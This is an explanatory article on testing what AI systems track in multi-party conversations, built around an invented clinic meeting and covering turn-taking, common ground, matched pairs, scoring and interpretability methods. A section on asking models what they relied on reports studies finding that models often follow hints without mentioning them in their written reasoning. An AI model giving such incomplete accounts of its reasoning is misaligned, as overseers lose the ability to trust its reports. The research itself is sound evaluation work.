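# Testing what AI systems track in meetings, negotiations and multi-agent pipelines

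## Group conversation and how a language model receives it

Multi-party interaction is an exchange among three or more participants, who may be people, AI systems or a mixture. Examples include a project meeting, a negotiation between two companies' teams, and a pipeline in which several AI agents hand work to one another. An AI system that takes part has to track who is present, who said what and to whom, what each participant knows, and what the group has agreed. This is hard to test because a system can often produce the right answer from a name in the last line, or from how such conversations usually go, without tracking these things. Much of the vocabulary for describing the problem comes from sociologists, psychologists and philosophers who studied human conversation long before language models existed.

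### A meeting of four

In this invented example, a clinic holds a meeting before changing its appointment system. Ruth manages the clinic and chairs the meeting. Owen deals with the software supplier, Dalia looks after the computers, and Femi runs the front desk. Ruth asks whether they can switch on the 14th. Owen says that the supplier is ready and that it depends on the backups. "We can check those by the 12th," says Dalia. "The 14th, then," says Ruth. "Owen, will you tell them?" Owen says he will do it after lunch. Femi's phone rings and he goes out to take the call.

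While Femi is out, Dalia remembers that the 12th is a holiday and says her team will need until the 16th. "Let's say the 18th," says Ruth. She looks at Owen. "Does that work for you?" "It does," says Owen. Femi comes back in and says, "I'll put up the notice for patients tonight. Same date as you're giving the supplier?"

"Yes" is true but would mislead Femi, who left when the date was still the 14th. If Owen says only that, patients will read the wrong date on the door. Anyone who sat through the whole meeting could see this and tell Femi that the date has moved. An AI assistant answering in Owen's place would need to have registered that "you" means Owen, that the 18th has replaced the 14th, and that Femi was out of the room when the date changed.

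If Ruth and Owen had met alone, Ruth's "you" could only mean Owen, only Owen could speak next after her, and each would have heard everything the other had. With a third person in the meeting, all of this has to be inferred.

### Who is taking part, and in what role

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Forms of Talk* (1981), thought the words "speaker" and "hearer" too crude for group talk. When only two people are talking, the official hearer is always the person the speaker is addressing. In a larger gathering, some people have an official place in the conversation, and Goffman calls them ratified participants. Others are bystanders, who are merely within earshot and may overhear by accident or eavesdrop on purpose. Having an official place is separate from listening. For example, Femi could be in his chair but still thinking about his phone call while a patient in the corridor catches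 every word.

A speaker usually directs a remark to one of the ratified participants, the addressee. The others are side participants, whom Goffman calls "unaddressed" recipients. People swap these positions from one remark to the next, often with only a glance. Goffman describes a passenger in the front seat of a taxi who alternates between talking to friends in the back and talking to the driver, leaving the driver to work out who is being addressed.

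Clark and Carlson (1982) argue in *Hearers and speech acts* that a speaker performs two acts with every utterance. The first is the ordinary one, such as a request to the addressee, and the second informs all the participants, including side participants, of the first. When Ruth says "Owen, will you tell them?", she asks something of Owen and lets Dalia and Femi know that she has asked him. Because Femi was there when Ruth asked Owen, he can come back from his call and talk about the date "you're giving the supplier".

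An AI note-taker is hard to place in this scheme. It picks up everything and is rarely addressed, like an overhearer, but the people in the room may know it is there and phrase things for the record. *On the part of ratified participants* (2014) treats a person whom analysts would commonly class as an overhearer as a ratified "third party" if the speaker means to communicate something to them. By that reasoning, an AI note-taker changes from an overhearer to a third party whenever someone says "for the minutes".

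### Who speaks next

The classic account of turn-taking comes from Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, who worked from recordings of natural conversation. They observed that people overwhelmingly talk one at a time, mostly with little or no gap or overlap, although nobody has fixed the order or the length of the turns beforehand. To explain this they proposed a few rules about the floor, meaning the right to speak at a given moment. The rules apply at each point where the current speaker could be finished, which may be the end of a sentence, a phrase or a single word:

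1. If the speaker has selected someone to go next, that person has the right and the obligation to speak, and nobody else has.
2. If the speaker has selected no one, anybody else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may carry on, and the rules apply again at the next possible ending.

A speaker can select who talks next by attaching a name or a glance to something that calls for a response, such as a question or a complaint. A name alone is not enough. An answer is directed to the person who asked, but it does not select that person to speak next. In one of the recordings, somebody asks Oscar about the musicians he has worked for, and two other people join in as he lists the bands. Owen's "It does" likewise leaves anyone free to speak next, and Femi does. Speakers can also select someone by relying on what people in the group know about each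 other. If one member of a couple suggests a film to another couple, the invitation selects someone from the other couple, not the speaker's spouse. At Ruth's table, "Has the supplier confirmed?" would select Owen without a name or a glance.

The number of people in a conversation affects how they take turns. In a pair, a listener who passes up a chance to speak will still get the next turn eventually. With three people, somebody else may take it, so anyone who wants to speak has to start at the first opportunity, and turns tend to get shorter. With four, the conversation can split into two. Sacks and colleagues also noticed that the next turn tends to go to the person who spoke just before the current speaker, partly because people often query what they have just heard. If this always happened, one person in a group of three would be left out, and two in a group of four.

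This bias makes AI systems harder to test, because a program that always named the previous speaker as the addressee would often be right without tracking anything. When Ruth asked "Does that work for you?", it would pick Dalia, who had just spoken, even though Ruth was looking at Owen.

Replies are useful evidence about such cases because a person's turn shows how they understood the one before it. Sacks and colleagues treat this as a proof procedure for the analyst. Owen's "It does", for example, is good evidence that he took the question as his to answer. A tester can use the reply to establish the correct answer, but then has to keep it out of the model's input, since a model given the reply can name Owen merely because he spoke next.

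Meetings with a chair follow a partly different system. The chair has the right to speak first and again after each other speaker, and can use those turns to choose who speaks next. In a formal debate, the whole speaking order is fixed. Ruth's meeting is looser than both. The 1974 rules are a first model, which its proposers called "in several respects incorrect or insufficient". They describe people who listen live and anticipate the end of a sentence. A system that summarises a finished transcript doesn't have to do that, but one that talks in the meeting does.

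### What the group takes for granted

Common ground is what the participants all take for granted and know that they all take for granted. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Common Ground* (2002), starts from the simple case in which it is the same thing as common belief. A proposition φ is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Writing E for "everyone in the group believes that" and C for "it is common belief that", this comes to:

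Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and so on.

In the simple case, a speaker presupposes whatever they believe to be common belief, and they can be wrong about this. By Stalnaker's definitions, a proposition is common belief only if every member of the group believes that it is, so one member's mistake about what the others believe can prevent it. Real conversations depart from the simple case, for instance when people go along with an assumption or a pretence.

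Femi is that person. When he sits down again, the new date is common ground among Ruth, Owen and Dalia but not among all four, because Femi still presupposes the 14th. In Stalnaker's logic, a group can also lack a common belief without it being common belief that they lack it. Here, Femi has no reason to ask whether the date has changed, so the correction has to come from somebody who noticed that he was out.

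Telling each person the same fact separately does not make it common ground either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message to Barney. Both men have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. One email addressed to both would have made it common ground. Similarly, an assistant that messages Femi privately about the 18th tells him the date but gives Dalia no reason to rely on him knowing it.

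People build common ground through what Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. One person presents an utterance, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "Have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. Until she answers, Alan has uttered a question but has not managed to ask it. A listener's evidence can be an "uh huh", a nod, a fitting next turn or continued attention, and it only needs to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

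Agreement requires more than understanding. Owen's "It does" shows that he understood Ruth and accepts the 18th. Dalia says nothing. She is probably content with the date because it falls after the 16th, but the words alone do not show whether she has agreed or only failed to object.

Experimental evidence indicates that a person's role in a conversation matters beyond what they have heard. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had "directors" talk with two partners in succession to arrange a set of unusual figures. With the first partner, directors went from long descriptions to short, definite ones as the pair built up common ground. Directors kept the short descriptions if the second partner had sat in on that conversation as a silent side participant, but became less efficient if the second partner had not been a participant, even when that partner had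 heard the talk and seen the figures.

That comparison comes close to what *Unconfounding Common Ground* calls for, which is an experiment that holds the information constant and varies only whether it is common. Otherwise, a simpler theory, that people just use what they know, explains the results equally well. Similarly, an AI assistant that gives Femi the 18th may have noticed the gap in his knowledge, or it may have repeated the latest date it had.

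### From the room to the model

A language model receives very little of the scene in the clinic directly. In a common setup, speech recognition turns the audio into text, and speaker-labelling software groups stretches of the recording by voice and labels each group with a name or something like "Speaker 2". The resulting script omits Ruth's glance at Owen and Dalia's nod, if she gave one, and it records Femi's exit only if the software logs who comes and goes. A model that takes in audio also receives the tone of voice, but still not the glance.

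Goffman borrowed an example from classroom research in which a teacher tells a class to listen, announces a ten o'clock assembly, and then tells one child to stop wiggling. Without the teacher's posture and tone, a reader could easily take the three remarks for one continuous speech to the whole class.

Labelling errors, by contrast, attribute words to the wrong person. If the software mistakes Owen's voice for Dalia's, "It does" appears under her name, and the script shows Dalia agreeing to the 18th and Owen saying nothing. A model could process that script without error and still be wrong about who agreed to the date.

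Next, software splits the script into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one stream with the rest of the model's input, such as the developer's instructions. Role tags in the stream mark which text comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. These tags suit a conversation between one person and one assistant. A developer who pastes in the clinic's meeting may well put all of it under a single user tag, so that only the names, which are ordinary text, distinguish Ruth, Owen, Dalia and Femi. If Owen reads out an email from Ruth, her words appear under his name.

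Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token starts as a list of numbers, a vector, and a stack of layers revises it step by step. Attention is the part of each layer in which tokens draw on one another. From each token's vector the model computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The attention weight that token i gives to token j, which must be token i itself or an earlier one, is

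w(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over every token m up to and including i. The weights for each token add up to 1. The model multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the results together and uses the total to update token i. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads that have their own queries, keys and values. In this way the vector for "you" in Femi's question can take in something from "Owen, will you tell them?" many lines earlier. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the end of the stream into probabilities for the next token.

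The vectors a model computes as it processes text are its activations. The basic design has no dedicated place in them for a list of participants. If a model keeps such a list, it has to build it from the text, either in its activations or in notes it writes as it goes.

### Three meanings of "attends to"

Suppose the script contains a line saying that Femi left to take a call, and somebody asks whether the assistant attends to that line when it answers Femi. The question is ambiguous, so people who argue about it may be talking about different things.

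They may mean that the tokens in the line receive high attention weights. A developer with access to the model's internals can read those weights. But each weight belongs to one head in one layer, the value it multiplies may contain little useful information, and later layers can cancel whatever it added. Researchers disagree about how much attention weights explain a model's output.

They may mean that the information is present in the activations. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts, say, whether Femi was in the room when the date changed. The probe can succeed even when the assistant answers only "Yes", because information can be present in the activations without affecting the output.

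Or they may mean that the line changes what the model does. With the line in the script, the assistant tells Femi that the date is now the 18th and that it moved while he was out. If the script instead has Femi stay and hear the change, the assistant just says yes. This sense matters most for deployment, because what patients read on the door depends on the answer Femi gets, whatever the activations contained. But a single good answer is weak evidence that the line changed the model's behavior, because an assistant that repeats the latest date whenever anybody mentions one would also have given Femi the 18th, with or without the line about his phone call.

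## Changing one feature of a conversation to see what a model uses

A tester can check whether the line about Femi's phone call affects the assistant's replies by comparing its replies to two versions of the script, one in which Femi leaves and one in which he stays. Two versions of a conversation that differ in only one feature are called a matched pair.

### Building a pair

Before running anything, the tester writes down which details should affect the answer. Here, what Femi believes about the date should depend on whether he heard it change, and his name and job should make no difference. This determines which feature to edit and what the right answer is for each version. The tester then writes both versions, reads them side by side for accidental differences, gives each to the model in a fresh session, and compares the answers. In a pipeline of agents, the comparison should include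 whatever record the agents pass on, since the answer can be correct even when they all share a false fact.

Swapping speaker labels tests whether a model uses information about who said what. If "We can check those by the 12th" appears under Owen's name instead of Dalia's, Owen is the one who promised to check the backups. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) makes the same edit in audio by having a different voice speak the same words.

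Changing who asks a question tests whether a model connects the question to the person asking it. For example, the answer to "What did I say I'd do?" depends on whether Owen or Dalia asks. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for group conversations, includes a case where a system failed to make this connection. A participant asked a question that depended on their own earlier message. The system searched for similar text and returned three near-identical posts by a more talkative participant, but not the asker's message. Every post carried its author's name, but the search didn't use the names.

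Removing an utterance is a form of ablation, which means removing one input to see how much performance depends on it. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, found that the dialogue models of the time were rarely sensitive to missing or reordered utterances. Removing a line cleanly is hard because later lines may depend on it. Without "Owen, will you tell them?" nobody has the job of telling the supplier, but Owen's reply and Femi's later remark about the date "you're giving the supplier" have to be removed too.

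Having someone leave the room tests whether a model tracks what each person knows. Psychologists have long used this change to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, knows or wants. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has distinguished where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

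### Holding the rest fixed

Deleting the line about Femi's call also makes the script shorter and removes a mention of his name, so a model could be reacting to either. It is safer to replace the line with a harmless one of similar length, in which Femi's phone rings and he silences it.

The wording of the question can cause the same problem. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used questions about a story that differed in their verbs and in whether they named a character. The researchers suspected that these differences had driven the results of one model, Olmo2 13b, so they rewrote the questions to be nearly identical, for example "At the start of the story, the book was in" and "At the end of the story, the book was in". The overall pattern held, so the original wording is unlikely to explain the results.

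A subtler problem is that Femi's leaving changes both whether his belief is out of date and which date is the right answer. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) separates the two with some pairs that change only the status of the belief, some that change only the answer, and some that change both. At the clinic, a pair of the first sort could have the date move from the 14th to the 18th while Femi is out in one version, and from the 18th to the 14th while he is listening in the other. He believes the date is the 14th in both versions. A program that always names the latest date gets only the second version right, and one that always names the original date gets only the first.

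Sahin and colleagues also wrote versions with no minds in them. A photograph taken before an object moves still shows the old location, just as Sally still believes the object is there, and a copied list in Python keeps its old values when the original changes. A model that does equally well on these versions may be using a general method for keeping old and new versions of things apart. That method would be enough for telling Femi the date, but it would give little reason to expect the model to understand his motives.

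Edits can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) discusses a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is transparent, a person looking at it should know it holds popcorn, whatever the label says. A model that gets this wrong may be poor at tracking beliefs, or it may have failed to connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. The paper recommends control conditions for such extra demands. A tester could ask separately whether the contents are visible or, in the clinic example, whether Femi was in the room when Ruth said the 18th.

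### When the answer should change and when it should not

A model that changes its answer after every edit would pass any test made only of edits that should change the answer. A good test therefore needs some pairs that measure sensitivity, meaning that the answer changes when it should, and others that measure invariance, meaning that it stays the same when the edit is irrelevant. To test invariance, the edit could change Femi's name. A better edit would have him go out to take a call and come back before anybody mentions the new date, because this catches a model that treats any mention of leaving as a sign of outdated knowledge.

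In this invented example, a tester runs two models on 100 pairs of each kind.

| | Changed its answer when it should have | Changed its answer when it should not have | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 70 points | 5 points |
| Model B | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 points | 6 points |

A tester who ran only the first kind of pair would rate the two models equally. The standard error indicates how far a difference is likely to wander by chance if the tester repeats the experiment with new pairs. With p₁ and p₂ as the two proportions and n₁ and n₂ as the numbers of pairs, it is

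√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

The standard error is √(0.0016 + 0.0009) = 0.05 for model A and √(0.0016 + 0.0024), or about 0.063, for model B. Two standard errors either side of the difference give a range of roughly 60 to 80 points for A and 7 to 33 for B. B's difference is probably real, since its range stays above zero, but it is small, and only A shows strong selective tracking.

B's 60 unwanted changes might come from the edits to irrelevant details, or B might answer even the same script differently from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Running the unchanged version of each script twice helps distinguish these causes. If B's answer differs between the two runs in 55 of 100 scripts, B is unstable and the edits added little, but if it differs in only 5, the edits probably caused most of the changes.

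Repeating a test without the changed feature can alter the result a good deal. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about an experiment run with Redwood Research's automated research software, looks at models that switch to the right answer after seeing a hint. Some of them might have answered correctly on a second try without the hint. The researchers therefore took the questions that a model had got wrong without a hint, ran each one five times in total without a hint, and dropped any that the model ever got right, which removed about 41% of them.

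The formula above also assumes that the pairs are independent. Twenty pairs based on the clinic's meeting are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than twenty pairs from different meetings. One remedy is to recalculate the result many times, each time on a random selection of scenarios with all their pairs included, and see how much the result varies.

Testers can use McNemar's test when the outcome is a yes or no both before and after an edit. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) applies it to experiments that rewrite one thing a person said and check whether the assistant's next turn contains a particular kind of response. The test uses only the pairs in which the outcome changed. If the rewriting has no effect, changes in each direction should be equally likely. For example, if 12 pairs change from no to yes and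 3 from yes to no, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time, so the rewriting probably had an effect.

Counting how often the answer changes doesn't measure whether the new answer is right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) uses a stricter measure, contrast consistency, in which a model gets credit for a set of near-identical inputs only if it answers all of them correctly. If two versions have different right answers, an assistant that gives the same reply to both can reach 50% accuracy, but its contrast consistency is zero.

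### What happens when the labels are wrong

*Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) shows how much the choice of test material matters. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on questions about meetings. The model answered 84.4% correctly when the transcript had correct speaker labels and 81.8% when it had none, so it evidently didn't need to know who was speaking for most of those questions.

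Part of the reason is that transcripts contain other clues. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-terra 120 unlabelled dialogues, several of them from well-known collections of meeting recordings. Its count of the participants was exactly right in about 34% of the dialogues and off by at most one in 72%. Removing the labels therefore leaves some information about the speakers, although counting them isn't the same as identifying who said what.

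They then built a benchmark, SpeakerBind, with questions that can seldom be answered from the content alone. Several users talk separately to the same assistant about the same topics, and one of them later asks something like "What hobbies did I practice?" The same model scored 71.9% on SpeakerBind with labels and 24.2% without.

Next, the researchers replaced the written labels with markers computed from each speaker's voice, and accuracy was 70.4%. When they then attached the relevant statements to the wrong speakers, accuracy measured against the original answers fell to 2.95%. A model that tracked speakers perfectly would score zero, because every relevant fact now belongs to someone else, so the drop is good evidence that the model was using the markers. On the meeting questions, the same reassignment lowered the score only from 83.7% to 66.8%.

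A system can pass this kind of test and still be unreliable. *PERSIST* (2026), a memory system for spoken dialogue, scored the record with the correct speaker higher in 96.47% of 397 pairs that differed only in the speaker. But on the harder task of finding one remark in a long history, it ranked the right record first among all the candidates only 60% of the time for the same type of question.

### Scores, and how far people agree

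Ordinary accuracy can overstate a model's ability when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether a participant knows the current date, and the answer is yes for 90 of them. A program that always answers yes scores 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each class of answer. The program gets all of the yes cases right and none of the no cases, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Testers can also balance the test material. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) uses a set of two-turn dialogues in which the second turn comes from the same speaker half the time and from a new speaker the other half. Open-source speech models made disproportionately more errors when the speaker changed.

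All these scores need a right answer to compare with, and for real meetings that usually comes from people who read the transcript and label it. Testers measure how well these annotators agree, correcting for the agreement they would reach by luck. For two annotators the usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Say two people label 100 remarks as addressed to one person or to the whole group. They agree on 86, and each picks "one person" 80 times. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the remarks, so kappa is 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56. That is much less impressive than 86%.

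Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that confusing the 14th with the 15th counts as a smaller disagreement than confusing it with the 30th.

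Low agreement between annotators limits what a model's score can mean. If people match one another on 86% of remarks, a model that matches one of them on 86% is doing about as well as another person would. A later model that reaches 95% may only have picked up that annotator's habits. Sometimes the conversation itself leaves the answer unclear. Careful readers could disagree about whether Dalia, who said nothing, accepted the 18th, and a test that allows only one answer would penalise a model for a reasonable reading. Testers can drop such items, which makes the test easier than a real meeting, or keep them and check whether the model is unsure where people are.

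A human baseline, the score people get on the same test, helps here too. Hu and colleagues advise measuring it instead of assuming that people get everything right. They cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered theory-of-mind stories, though still better than the models. The comparison is fair only if the people read the same script as the model and don't watch the meeting.

### Shortcuts and familiar test items

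A model can score highly on a theory-of-mind test and fail when one detail changes. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on stories in which an object moves while somebody is away. It scored 97.5% on the original stories, but 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them instead of inside. All the original stories involved a false belief, so a program that always named the old location would have got full marks. The researchers added true-belief stories to a companion task about mislabelled containers, and suggested pairing hard questions with easy ones and giving credit only when both answers are right.

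Newer models have done better. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories on the same principles, because the old ones were public and might have been in the training data. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reason in writing before they answer, got most of the variants right but failed almost completely on two kinds. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase in the same room. In its reasoning, Claude described this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although he could presumably see the flower as he came in. de Haan and colleagues think that these items require picturing the scene. Such cases are worth including in a new test, but the study used only a handful of stories and the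 models are no longer the latest, so its results don't show how current models would score.

An improved score is hard to interpret when the model may have trained on the test items. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for updating a model on the items it failed. They compare it to a multiplication program that stores each missed problem in a table, and so gets more answers right without learning to multiply. Meeting transcripts raise a similar worry because two standard collections, AMI and ICSI, date from the 2000s. A model trained on large amounts of web text may well have seen them, along with published questions and answers about them.

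Matched pairs offer some protection against memorised answers. A model that has memorised who proposed what in a public meeting will tend to keep giving the original answer after a tester swaps the labels, which shows that it is relying on memory. Edited versions also stop working once they are public, so testers need newly written conversations, including some that they never release. Using a model with downloadable weights helps too, because nobody can quietly update it between rounds.

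### Asking the model what it relied on

A model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what changed its answer, so asking the assistant why it told Femi about the change may be misleading, though it would be much quicker.

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions the information it used, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

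Newer models still have this problem. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* covers thirty of them, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All of them sometimes followed wrong hints, and the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the ones they followed. However, the researchers could see only summaries of the newest models' reasoning, which may have omitted some mentions of the hints.

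The exact percentages should be treated with caution because another model usually decides whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The same post found that two judge models gave quite different rates for the same transcripts. Young describes an earlier comparison of three classification methods on 10,276 cases. The overall rates varied by 12.9 points, and for one type of hint, agreement between methods was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.06.

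Where information arrives can also affect whether a model records its decision to use it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models text that revealed a user's preferences, such as political views. The identical text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the text had come from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This is a problem for meeting assistants, which may well receive their transcripts through a tool.

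Models are also unreliable when asked to predict their own behavior. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, use a person's age and education to guess whether they earned over $50,000. Each model then proposed a change to those details that would reverse its guess, and the researchers tested whether it did. When the models could propose any change, 97% worked on average, often because the changes were far larger than necessary. But only 36% worked when the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the guess. Larger models seem to do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models on different tasks, and success rates rose by about 12 points with each doubling in size.

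A model's explanations still carry some information about its behavior, so they can suggest which pair of conversations to build next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that people predicted a model's answers to edited questions better after reading its explanations, though the benefit depended on how the researchers made the edits. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy, and further training improved the reports. If an assistant says it corrected Femi because he had been out of the room, the tester can write a version in which he stayed and see whether the assistant still corrects him.

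## What can be read from inside a model

A tester who has a model's weights can also look for Femi's absence in the model's internal computation, using attention weights, probes or activation patching. Of the three, only activation patching directly tests whether the model uses the information.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are the easiest part of a model to read. A tester can colour each word of the clinic's script by the weight it gets while the model answers Femi. The words with the most weight may not be the reason for the answer.

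In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this idea on models that classified texts, answered questions about them, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. They worked mainly with BiLSTMs, an older design that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention mechanism weights these vectors, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum.

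If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters. One is how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. Another is the gradient, which is how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word. Jain and Wallace compared how attention and these measures rank the words, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. The other two measures usually agreed better with each other than with the attention weights.

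Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found another set that highlighted "was" and led to practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found similar alternatives for many other texts. An exception was a model that recognised diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words were decisive. When that model had found signs of diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction.

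A small example shows how very different weights can give the same result. With two tokens, attention produces

a·v₁ + (1 − a)·v₂,

where a is the weight on the first token and v₁ and v₂ are the two vectors. Moving an amount δ of weight from the second token to the first changes the result by δ(v₁ − v₂). If the two vectors hold nearly the same information, this is close to zero even when δ is large. In a BiLSTM, any word's vector can hold information from the whole text, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this was the cause. In simpler models without this mixing, attention agreed much better with the gradients. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so they may well have the same problem.

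Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text. In a trained model, other parts of the network compute the weights, and all the parts learn together. Weights that the model would never produce are weak evidence about the ones it does produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity". If Ruth tells Femi the new date, that explains why he knows it, even though Dalia could have told him instead.

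To support this, Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced a model to give every word equal weight. Its score for sorting news articles barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention hardly mattered for that task, so the task couldn't show whether attention explains anything. They then trained whole models to copy the original predictions while using different weights. The models succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave various weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights from the copying models. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but they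 too warned against treating it as the one faithful account.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute was mostly about simple classifiers with one attention mechanism. In a transformer, a tester also has to choose which head's weights to look at.

The choice of attention head affects how well attention weights show which text a model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models two passages with conflicting answers to a question. One passage might put a football club's headquarters in Ankara and the other in Calgary, so the model's answer revealed which passage it had used. They then checked whether the attention weights pointed to the same passage. Weights from a head in the last layer were often no help. Searching all the layers for the head that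 did most to favour the chosen answer over its rival worked better. The five highest weights from that head removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used. Even this method did worse on longer passages and tended to favour the earlier passage. The task resembles finding out whether an assistant took a meeting date from "The 14th, then" or "Let's say the 18th", but the five models tested were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and a meeting transcript is much longer than two passages.

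High attention can also have nothing to do with meaning. Transformers often give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of the input, called attention sinks, regardless of what those tokens are. If the clinic's script opens with Ruth's name, a high weight on it may reflect only its position. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a certain word, and the attention patterns were nearly identical whether or not the model used it.

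Raising attention doesn't reliably improve performance either. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made four small models give more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected help models retain context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but they measured this only over a distance of five tokens, so their results are suggestive. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly, OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at long ones, and LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though they ran that test only twice. Adding commas between clauses did help some models. Dangal and Shakya's explanation is that a token contributes through the information in its vector, and that extra attention to it adds little.

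*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes experiments that separate the effect of a token's attention weight from the effect of its value vector. Researchers can replace the token's value vector while keeping all the attention weights fixed, or set the weight on the token to zero and leave the values alone. Both interventions provide much better evidence than reading the attention weights does.

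### Probes

To build a probe for Femi's absence, a tester would write several hundred scripts in which he hears the new date in half and misses it in the other half. The tester runs the model on each script and saves the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe then learns a vector w and a number b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 when Femi missed the change and close to 0 when he heard it. The model itself stays the same throughout. The tester then measures the probe's balanced accuracy on scripts about other meetings, which played no part in its training.

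A high score alone does not show that the activations represent Femi's absence. The probe may have learned to detect a phone call, so the test scripts should include some in which he takes a call and comes back in time. A powerful probe can also learn to work out the answer itself from the words in the script. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard safeguards. One is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as labels they assign to words at random. If the probe learns those equally well, its success on the real task means little. The other is conditional probing, which measures how much the activations add when the probe already has an obvious clue, such as whether the script mentions a phone.

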